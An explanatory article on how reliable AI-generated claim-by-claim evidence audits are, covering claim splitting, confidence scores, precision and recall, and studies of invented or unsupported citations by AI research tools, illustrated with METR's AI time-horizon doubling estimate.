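# Can AI-generated claim-by-claim evidence audits be trusted for forecasting and strategy research?

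## What a claim-by-claim evidence audit contains

An evidence audit is a table that breaks a text into separate claims and gives, for each one, the evidence found, a verdict and usually a confidence score. Human fact-checkers do the same work by hand, a few claims at a time. AI systems can now split a long report into claims, search the web for each one and fill in the whole table. Such audits are appealing in forecasting and strategy research because a paper on how fast AI will advance may rest on a hundred statements about benchmarks, budgets, laws and earlier predictions, and few readers will check more than a handful. Before relying on an audit instead, readers need to understand what its entries mean, since they are easy to misread.

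Take a sentence of a kind common in writing about AI progress: the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, which published it in March 2025 in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An invented audit row for the sentence might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Verdict | Confidence |
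|---|---|---|---|
| The length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months | METR, March 2025 | Supported | 95% |

The claim column holds one statement from the audited text, reworded if necessary to make sense on its own. The source column identifies the document the checker used, and fuller audits include the passage. The verdict is the checker's label for the claim, such as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A source supports a claim when someone who reads the source in context finds the same statement there, but the claim can still be false because the source may be mistaken or old. The confidence score is the checker's estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. It is only useful if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 in 100 verdicts scored at 90% are correct.

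On November 20, 2026, METR published a newer estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Every cell of the invented row is still defensible, but a reader who takes the row to mean that task length now doubles every seven months is wrong by a factor of about two.

### Four questions in one row

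The trouble is that a single verdict and a single percentage seem to answer four questions at once:

1. Is this in the source?
2. Is it true now?
3. How sure should we be?
4. Does it matter to the conclusion?

Whether the claim is in the source takes some knowledge of what METR measured. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. For each AI model it then fitted a logistic curve that gives the model's probability of success as a function of the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date, so that

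H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. In March 2025 METR estimated T at around seven months, over the previous six years.

So "length" in the claim means human working time, and "can complete" means a success rate of one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements and definitions, warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, that it can do any intellectual task a person could do in two hours, or that it has an even chance of success on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third.

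The audited sentence leaves out the 50% success rate, the restriction to software tasks and the six-year period. The opening summary of METR's own post also omits the 50%, so a checker using only the summary would reasonably mark the claim "supported", though one using the methods could fairly choose "partly supported". "Supported" seems right for the number itself. Omitting the six-year period is more misleading, because it makes a historical average read like the current rate.

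The seven-month doubling time still holds as an average since 2019, but all the recent figures are far shorter. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period was unchanged at 196 days, which METR calls seven months. METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is based on newer and harder tasks, so the increase from 89 days is not evidence of a slowdown.

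A checker did not need to wait for any of this, because the doubt was already in the cited work. In the March 2025 post, METR warned that recent trends might predict the future better than trends from before 2024. METR also reported a doubling time of under three months on a separate set of real software tasks, though it suspected that part of the difference came from how others had estimated the human times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later conference version of the paper, gives the seven-month doubling time and, in the same sentence of its abstract, notes that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. An audit that stops at one matching sentence will miss these caveats.

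The 95% could mean at least three things. If it is the probability that METR published the figure, it is too low, since anyone can open the post and check. If it is the probability that the current doubling time is near seven months, it is far too high. If it describes the quality of the measurement, checking it takes more work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, does part of that work. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but some of those times come from a few attempts, and others are estimates for tasks that no human completed. Accounting for that uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by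 a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A row about the doubling time therefore deserves more confidence than a row about how long a task a model can handle today, even if both quote METR correctly. The reanalysis leaves open whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The choice of tasks also matters, and the January update alone cut METR's post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. These are errors of 10 or 20%, but choosing between the long-run average and the recent trend changes the answer by half, and the row has no column for that choice.

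Whether the claim matters to the conclusion depends on the text around it. In an essay on the history of AI benchmarks, changing the seven months to five would leave everything else the same. In a forecast that extrapolates the trend, the claim is decisive, meaning that the conclusion would change if the claim were false, because a seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3-fold a year and a 3.6-month one means about tenfold. An ordinary audit table gives the claim one row in either case, just as it does for a misspelled name.

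### The stages, and the systems that carry them out

An audit has five stages. The system first splits the text into claims. It then searches for sources on each claim, or opens the source that the text already cites. Next, it compares the claim with the source and chooses a verdict. It then attaches a confidence score. Finally, it combines the results into a summary, which may be a percentage, a paragraph or a list of the worst problems. An error can enter at any stage and carry through to the later ones. If the splitting stage drops "over the past six years" from a claim, the system will search for the wrong evidence, and even a competent verdict will be about a claim the text didn't make.

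Three kinds of system produce these audits. One is a fact-checking pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs, usually with a language model following a narrow instruction at each step. A person can inspect what passed between the steps and so find out whether a bad verdict came from a bad search or a bad comparison. But the pipeline is rigid, so one built to fetch five search results per claim will fetch five whether the claim is a trivial date or a disputed causal argument.

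A deep research system is an AI agent that runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. A user can also give it a document to check and ask for a table of verdicts. The agent decides where to search and when to stop, so it can trace the seven-month figure from a blog post to METR's original publication and then to the update. However, it doesn't separate the stages of the audit, and the finished table may be the only record of them. The audit is also written by AI, so its own citations need checking.

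Blog post reviewers are tools that read a draft or published post and comment on particular passages, as an editor would. They tend to comment on logic, tone or missing counterarguments as well as facts. Many comment only where they find a problem. This is convenient for writers but makes the comments harder to use as an audit, because a passage without a comment may have passed a check or may never have been checked.

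### A working example

One large public audit is from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work with entries on people, organisations and publications, many of them connected with AI safety. Its *All Source Checks* page covers 10,239 records, each automatically compared with one or more external sources. Readers would want to know who operates the wiki and which AI model produced the verdicts before relying on them, but the page includes neither.

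The table has seven columns: type, entity, claim, verdict, confidence, sources and the date of the last check. The opening view shows 50 records, of which 24 are citations (footnotes in the wiki's entries), 25 are publications (such as papers and policy reports) and one is a personnel record linking the forecaster Eli Lifland to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The checker used one source for each record and last ran on all 50 on April 29, 2026. The verdicts in this view are confirmed, partial, contradicted and unverifiable. A panel above the table also shows a count of outdated records and two percentages, 74% verified correct and 98% accurate, which differ because they have different denominators.

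Most cells in the claim column don't state a claim. A typical cell reads "Wikipedia Views - Footnote 47", and a reader has to click on the row to see the evidence. For publications, the cell is a title, and the audit seems to check whether the wiki's record of the publication matches the publication itself. One publication with the verdict "contradicted" has the title "Noc0XHBqf4", which looks like a database identifier in the wrong field. This is a real error and worth fixing, but it is far from what most people would understand by a contradicted claim.

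The confidence column is also hard to interpret. The mistitled publication is marked "contradicted" at 95%, while two footnotes are marked "contradicted" at 30%. Either the 30% means low confidence in the verdict, which makes "contradicted" an odd label, or it measures something else, perhaps how likely the footnote is to be right. The personnel record is marked "unverifiable" at 95%, which presumably means high confidence that the checker could not settle the matter.

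The table is still useful to the wiki's editors, who need a list of records to recheck, but its use to anyone else is limited. "Confirmed" means that an automated check found a match between a record and a source on a certain day. It adds no evidence about the person or event in the record beyond what the source already provides. If one of the wiki's footnotes cited METR's 2025 post for the seven-month figure, a check against that post would presumably confirm it, even though a different document has newer information. The label for outdated records would not apply, because it covers cases where the cited source itself has newer information, and the post has not changed.

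### Counting an audit's mistakes

To find out how good a checker is, researchers compare its verdicts with correct ones, typically from human experts. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, experts have established which are wrong or unsupported, and an audit has flagged some of them as bad. The counts here are invented:

| | Claim is wrong or unsupported | Claim is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
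| Audit flags the claim | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Audit passes the claim | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The error rate is the share of claims in the text that are wrong or unsupported, whatever the audit concluded (20 of 200, or 10%). Precision is the share of the audit's flags that are right (12 of 30, or 40%). Recall is the share of the bad claims that the audit caught (12 of 20, or 60%). The audit flagged 15% of the claims, a figure that is easy to mistake for the error rate but measures only how often the audit raised a flag. Low precision wastes the time of whoever follows up the flags. Low recall is worse for someone who plans to rely on the unflagged claims, because the eight missed errors are marked "supported" in the table.

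Overall agreement with the experts is a poor substitute for these measures. The audit above agrees with them on 174 of 200 claims (87%), but a program that passed every claim without reading it would agree on 90%.

Precision also depends on the share of claims in the text that are wrong. If the same checker audits a more careful report, with 1,000 claims of which 20 are wrong, and still catches 60% of the wrong claims and flags 10% of the sound ones, it raises 12 correct flags and 98 false ones. Its precision falls from 40% to 11%. Precision measured on a test set full of planted errors will therefore overstate the checker's precision on good work.

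All of these numbers depend on what counts as wrong and on how the text is split into claims. The seven-month claim is sound if the test is whether METR published it, but wrong if the test is whether it describes AI progress today, so the same flag is a false alarm in one study and a correct catch in another. That sentence could also count as a single claim or as separate claims about the rate, the period, the kind of task and the chance of success, and each way of counting gives the report a different error rate.

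## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

The number of claims found in a text depends on the method used to split it. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four methods on the same chatbot answers, and one produced nearly four times as many claims as another. Each method has to choose the sentences worth checking, split them into small claims, and restore the context that each claim needs to stand alone. Some do all three in a single prompt. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later because a sentence that the system drops usually has no row in the finished table.

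### Choosing the sentences

Fact-checkers call a statement check-worthy if it is factual and matters enough to justify the effort of checking. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) worked on a filter to find such statements for a company that scans news, debates and social media. They prompt the model to rank high-stakes and quantitative claims highest and personal stories very low, and to treat opinions, speculation and predictions as not check-worthy. This is sensible for a newsroom, but on a forecasting report the same prompt would remove the forecasts, and the audit would cover only the background facts.

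The filter also makes many mistakes on the material it is meant for. On statements from the 2016 US presidential debates, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 score of 0.69 for the check-worthy class and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.63. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) Correcting each score by the model's average error on similar, human-labelled statements raised the F1 scores to about 0.70 and 0.72. Both models are now out of date, but better ones may not eliminate these mistakes, because people disagree about what is worth checking.

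*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule. Its system extracts statements that involve numbers, dates, events, places or people, whether or not the report cites a source for them. This would catch METR's seven-month doubling time but could easily miss "oversight gets harder as models become more capable", which contains none of these and may matter much more to the argument.

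### From atomic facts to claims with context

Most current methods descend from FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split chatbot-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. They had a good reason for going below the sentence: ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The score for a text is

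FActScore = supported facts / all facts

ChatGPT scored 58%. The formula gives every fact the same weight, which Min and colleagues list as an assumption, and it doesn't penalise omissions. Suppose six of a biography's ten facts are supported, so it scores 60%. If the writer adds ten trivial truths, such as "she was a person" and "she had a career", the score rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%, even though the four errors remain.

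A splitter can inflate the score in the same way, even if the writer does nothing to raise it. One sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena became four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. *Core* (2024) showed that several such scores reward obvious or repetitive text, and introduced a filter that keeps only the informative claims. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter to ordinary biographies, FActScore changed by less than two percent for most splitting methods and by almost four percent for one. So the inflation is modest in normal use, and the greater danger is text tuned to score well.

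The Longwood House example came from SAFE, a 2024 system by Wei and colleagues that replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. SAFE also added a step that rewrites vague references such as "he" and another that discards irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE still extracted almost everything, including "3.2 is a number", while its relevance step sometimes removed claims that a checker could have verified. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a single event or state, and keeps the times, places and other modifiers that identify it. The model resolves references by reading up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after. Three raters compared the two methods' claim lists for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. However, the raters were looking for the list with the least unverifiable content, so we can learn little from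 their preference about what VeriScore misses.

Song and colleagues also dropped the requirement that claims be atomic. Their example is a sentence claiming that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Splitting that sentence into atomic facts would lose its point. Strategic writing has far more such sentences than biographies do.

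Missing context can also lead a checker to the wrong evidence. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. The atomic fact "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" looks true, because an athlete of the same name did win one. They propose two criteria for a repaired claim:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim must mean what it meant in the text.
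- **Minimality:** it should add as little as possible, so that as many documents as possible can support it.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" satisfies both. Adding her date of birth and club would make the claim harder to confirm, because many articles about her omit them.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A checker working from atomic facts was right 68.7% of the time, and three ways of restoring context raised its accuracy to between 73% and 76%. The checker still did poorly on unsupported claims, getting 22% of them right without context and at most 39% with it. In a separate experiment with artificial evidence, excessive context put between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims at risk of failing because of an added detail. The rate was lowest for the prompt that most restricted additions.

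Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, adds a check for ambiguity before it splits a sentence into claims. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both, or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't show which meaning is right, Claimify drops the sentence. Otherwise, it clarifies the sentence and splits it, typically putting inferred words in square brackets so that readers can see what the system added.

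Their test for lost context is more useful than asking people whether a claim looks complete. Take "John Smith supports government regulations", from a sentence about his views on a podcast about electric vehicles. It looks fine, but a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would then mark it false. So they write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both, and see whether the verdict changes. The last column below gives the share of claims for which it did, using Google Search:

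| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out | Verdict changes with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |

VeriScore excludes unverifiable material but also loses nearly half of the verifiable details, so Claimify is clearly the better compromise. With any of these methods, though, the verdict on roughly one claim in eight depends on context that the claim has lost (last column). Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o both to extract and to judge the claims, and tested only on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, so the exact figures may not apply to expert reports.

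### Claims without a citation of their own

Writers rarely repeat a citation after every sentence, so a checker that looks only at cited sentences will skip much of a report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with back-tracking, in which a language model identifies the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on and the system adds their citations to the sentence's own. In their example, a report cites a source for the claim that multi-junction solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes "this dramatic increase" to layers of different semiconductors and has no citation, so it inherits the previous sentence's citation. A sentence in the following paragraph, about solar farms needing less land, inherits it too.

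Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims in the reports that Han and colleagues examined had their own citation. Back-tracking to a citation in an earlier sentence raised the share that the system could check to about 91%. These figures are based on 728 ground-truth claims from just two reports. Choosing the earlier sentence by meaning also worked better than collecting every nearby citation, which found more of the right sources but mixed them with many wrong ones.

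An inherited citation is a guess about what the writer meant. If the guess is wrong, the checker will probably mark a sound claim "not supported" because it was matched to the wrong source. Claims with no source at all are a worse problem. The solar example ends with the claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, which has no source anywhere in the report. DEER puts this claim in a class it doesn't verify, so the most suspicious of the four sentences doesn't affect the factuality score, though it does lower a separate measure of how much of the report has evidence. A system like DeepResearchEval, which runs its own searches on uncited statements, would at least look for evidence.

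### A forecast in pieces

Consider this sentence from an imaginary report: "If compute growth slows after 2028, automated research probably arrives in the 2030s." Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, and automated research means AI systems doing AI research without people. A splitter that aims for short, atomic claims might produce these two rows, for which the evidence is also invented:

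| Fragment | Evidence found | Verdict | What the fragment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows after 2028 | A forecast that power shortages will slow growth from 2029 | Supported | The "if": the author never predicted a slowdown |
| Automated research arrives in the 2030s | A forecast with a median date of 2034 | Supported | "Probably", and the link to a slowdown |

Both fragments pass, so the audit reports that the sentence is fully supported. But neither source addresses the author's claim, which is about what happens to automated research if there is a slowdown. The second forecast might even assume that compute keeps growing quickly.

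Restoring "probably" to both fragments wouldn't fix this. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 60%, and the chance that automated research arrives in the 2030s is 40% with a slowdown (because it mostly comes later) and 90% without one. The overall chance of arrival in the 2030s is then

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60

Both hedged fragments are true, because a slowdown is probable and so is arrival in the 2030s. But the original sentence is false, because the probability of arrival in the 2030s given a slowdown is only 40%. Splitting can also make a true sentence look false. Suppose a slowdown has a 20% chance, and arrival in the 2030s has a 70% chance with a slowdown and a 20% chance without one, because it would then mostly come sooner. The overall chance of arrival in the 2030s is only 30%, so the second fragment is false even though the original sentence is true.

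A better claim for the table would be "The author thinks that if growth in compute slows after 2028, AI systems will more likely than not automate AI research between 2030 and 2039." Any figures the author used, such as past growth rates, can have their own rows. The inference from those figures to the forecast also needs a row, but a search engine is unlikely to settle whether it is sound.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use a checker that assesses each sentence whole and as written, with the full report as context. If any part is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. They chose this method to avoid noise from bad splitting. Their pilot study of AI-written reports also found errors including neglected qualifiers, overgeneralisation and reversed cause and effect. A checker that assesses the parts of a sentence separately has little chance of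 catching these errors, because they lie in how the parts fit together. However, a verdict alone doesn't show which part of a long sentence failed, so the reader has to find out from the written rationale.

### What splitting does to accuracy

Long claims are worth splitting because a checker may otherwise find good evidence for two parts and overlook the third. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this failure and recommends a strict rule for combining the verdicts on the parts: one refuted part refutes the whole claim, and if no part is refuted, one uncertain part makes the whole claim uncertain. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real-world claims about numbers, splitting improved the macro-F1 score (the average F1 across the possible verdicts) by 31.6%, although the system got some claims wrong because it had split them too finely or not enough.

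Other results are much less encouraging. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It advised against splitting until the method showed a clear benefit. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which also tested numerical claims, found that splitting made the checker worse. Sub-questions about side issues misdirected the model's reasoning, and sampling several lines of reasoning already covered the different aspects of a claim. This suggests that splitting helps less as models get better at handling a long claim at once.

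Part of the harm comes from errors compounding across fragments. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound fragments, and its mistakes are independent. Under the strict rule, which rejects a claim if any fragment fails, a sound claim split into four fragments passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Splitting has therefore raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. A looser rule would avoid this but let through claims with one bad part.

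The benefit of splitting a claim also depends on whether each fragment gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checkers that received separate evidence for each fragment with checkers that received the same evidence for all of them. Separate evidence raised F1 by about six points on the one dataset that had it. Shared evidence made almost no difference on that dataset, and on another, where the fragments were also noisy, it was accompanied by a drop of nearly seven points in macro-F1. An audit that splits a claim into four fragments but runs one search for all of them therefore gains little from the split.

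Researchers have tried to improve the splitting step. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adjusts how finely it splits the text, because a fixed rule works poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a model to do the splitting, but its remaining errors include accepting compound claims when the evidence supports only part of them, which splitting is supposed to prevent.

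Current splitters do fairly well on easier material. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 split passages. Eleven had problems, most often a slight change of meaning, and none had invented or omitted content. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006. These errors barely affect an overall score, but they matter more to a forecaster whose conclusion rests on one conditional sentence, because a slight change of meaning there can reverse the verdict while hardly moving the average.

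## Finding sources and citing them accurately

After splitting a text into claims, an audit has to attach a source to each one. The source may be one that the text already cites or one that the auditing system finds for itself, and AI systems make the same mistakes with both. A citation can fail in four ways, shown here with invented citations for METR's seven-month doubling time:

| Failure | Example |
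|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A plausible METR web address that never led anywhere |
| The link is dead | A real METR page that has since gone offline |
| The source is on the topic but doesn't support the claim | A METR post about time horizons that contains no doubling time |
| The source supports the claim but is weak, outdated or copied | A blog post that repeats the figure without a date |

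A program can detect broken links without understanding the page. Someone has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim, and judging whether the source is good enough takes some knowledge of where its information came from. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, makes a similar distinction and notes that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

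### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the largest test of whether cited pages exist, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten AI systems had cited in answers to research questions, plus 168,000 that three newer models had cited in answers to expert questions from 32 fields. If an address returned an error, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead page as stale if it had an archived copy and as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed, if it had none. Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% were hallucinated.

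These hallucination rates could be too high as well as too low, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that was never archived and later disappeared counts as invented.

They also found that deep research systems invented more links than models with ordinary web search, 10.7% against 4.8%. This comparison depends heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's deep research system invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary web search. Most of its failed links were to real pages that had gone offline, which suggests that it had found them through a search. Four other OpenAI models had no links to pages that had gone offline, so all their failed links were apparently invented, though each model cited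 only 300 to 400 links.

Invented links are now fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-checking program and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, which adds a point or two to the final rates. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

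Invented links are hard to excuse in an audit made today. But fixing them only makes the citations look better, and readers who click on a few and find real pages may assume the rest of the work is equally sound.

### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

*ReportBench* (2025) describes a typical citation error. OpenAI's deep research system wrote that "Kulkarni" and others had trained a model to write database queries by rewarding it when a query returned the correct answer. The cited paper does describe a reward scheme for this task, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. Someone named Kulkarni had written another paper on the same subject, which the system did not cite. A reader who followed the link and skimmed the page would probably have missed the error.

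Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how common such errors are. They gave 14 models web search and asked them to write reports with citations on a set of 130 research questions. A program then extracted each cited claim and tried to open its link. An AI judge decided whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and, separately, whether it supported the facts in the claim. The "reports produced" column below gives the share of questions for which the model wrote a report with valid citations.

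| Model | Reports produced | Link works | Page is relevant | Claim is supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
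| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

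Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the linked pages were relevant more than 80% of the time, but the judge found support for only 39–77% of claims. GPT-5.4, for example, had one failed link in 2,159 checks, but fewer than half of its claims were supported. A working link is therefore almost no evidence that a claim is supported.

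Small differences between models in this table probably mean little, because each model may have answered only about 30 of the 130 questions. Every figure for reports produced is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and several can't be shares of 130. The large gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss, and is a reason not to assume that the latest model cites best.

#### More searching, less support

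Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning actions such as running a search or opening a page. The table gives the share of claims that the judge found supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
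| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but the drop is in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude lost 28%, an average of 53%. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant throughout.

The decline looks real for GPT-5.4 and fairly convincing for Claude, but the paper gives no sample sizes for these results. A report based on two tool calls may contain very few citations, so 78.6% could be as few as 11 claims out of 14. The decline also doesn't show that an audit should stop after two searches. If a longer search produces four times as many claims, it yields far more supported claims at 58% support than the shorter search does at 80%, but the reader has to find them among many more unsupported ones.

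#### How far to trust the support figures

The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Suppose a five-sentence paragraph ends with its only citation, which the writer meant to cover just the last two sentences. If the source supports only those two, this rule scores the paragraph at 40%, while a rule that counted only the sentences the writer meant to cite would score it at 100%. If longer reports also have longer stretches without a citation, the rule could cause some of the decline seen with more tool calls. DEER's back-tracking, which assigns earlier citations by meaning, would avoid some of these mismatches.

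The judge also had to score each claim 1 or 0, with uncertain cases scored 0, so a claim it couldn't settle counts the same as one the source contradicts. For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper doesn't mention whether the support test had the same limit. If it did, a claim taken from page 12 of a PDF would usually fail. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a claim passes if the source is merely consistent with it.

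The judge is an AI model. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. Still, the gap between relevance and support is so wide that at least part of it would probably remain with better measurement.

### Where the citations go wrong

Onweller and colleagues suspect that models become overloaded when they have too many sources to combine. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation, based on three open-source deep research systems. Each system divides the work among several AI agents. Searchers extract or summarise what they find, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Facts and citations can get lost at every handover.

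Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each agent with the material that the agent had received. They looked for four errors:

- The sentence states something that its inputs don't support.
- It relies on an input that had no citation.
- It has no citation itself, although its inputs did.
- It cites some of the sources that it needs but not all.

Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, summaries that covered all the documents from a search had mistakes in 62% of sentences. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes were unsupported statements and the rest were citation errors, so the system often had the evidence in its notes but failed to connect it to the sentence.

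Two simple changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about five percentage points: instructing the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and giving it original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. The evidence is limited to 20 research tasks, and the AI judge matched human labels on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also checked. An audit can still apply the lesson by comparing one claim with one source at a time and keeping the original passage in the table. A deep research system that reads 80 pages and then fills in 200 rows from its notes relies on the step that went worst in these tests.

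### Why the studies give different numbers

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search and deep research products on 303 questions in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and downloaded every source that it listed. They then built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to an AI judge. Citation accuracy is

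citations that point to a supporting source / all citations

In their illustration, the error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per citation or per statement. Three of the answer's seven citations are wrong (43%), but only one of its six relevant statements has no support in any listed source (17%). For some statements, the supporting source is listed but cited for the wrong sentence.

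The five deep research products had citation accuracy between 50% and 79%, with GPT-5 at the top and Gemini at the bottom. Their rates of unsupported statements varied much more, from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. Perplexity's two scores are difficult to reconcile. It averaged about six citations per answer and 58% of them were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. For both to be true, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text, which explains why its abstract gives the range as 40–80%. These results show that miscitation is common, but they aren't reliable enough for choosing between products.

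*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SourceCheckup, a medical version of this test, to check whether the sources that models cite for medical statements support them. Doctors assessed the results independently. Even when models searched the web and gave valid links, their answers were not always fully supported. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the results, only 40–70% of the web addresses from models without search were valid. That is far below the rates in the newer studies, probably mainly because a model that can't search has to write the address from memory.

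Scoring an answer as a whole is also much stricter than scoring each statement separately, because errors compound across statements as they do across the fragments of a split claim. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of ten-statement answers will be fully supported.

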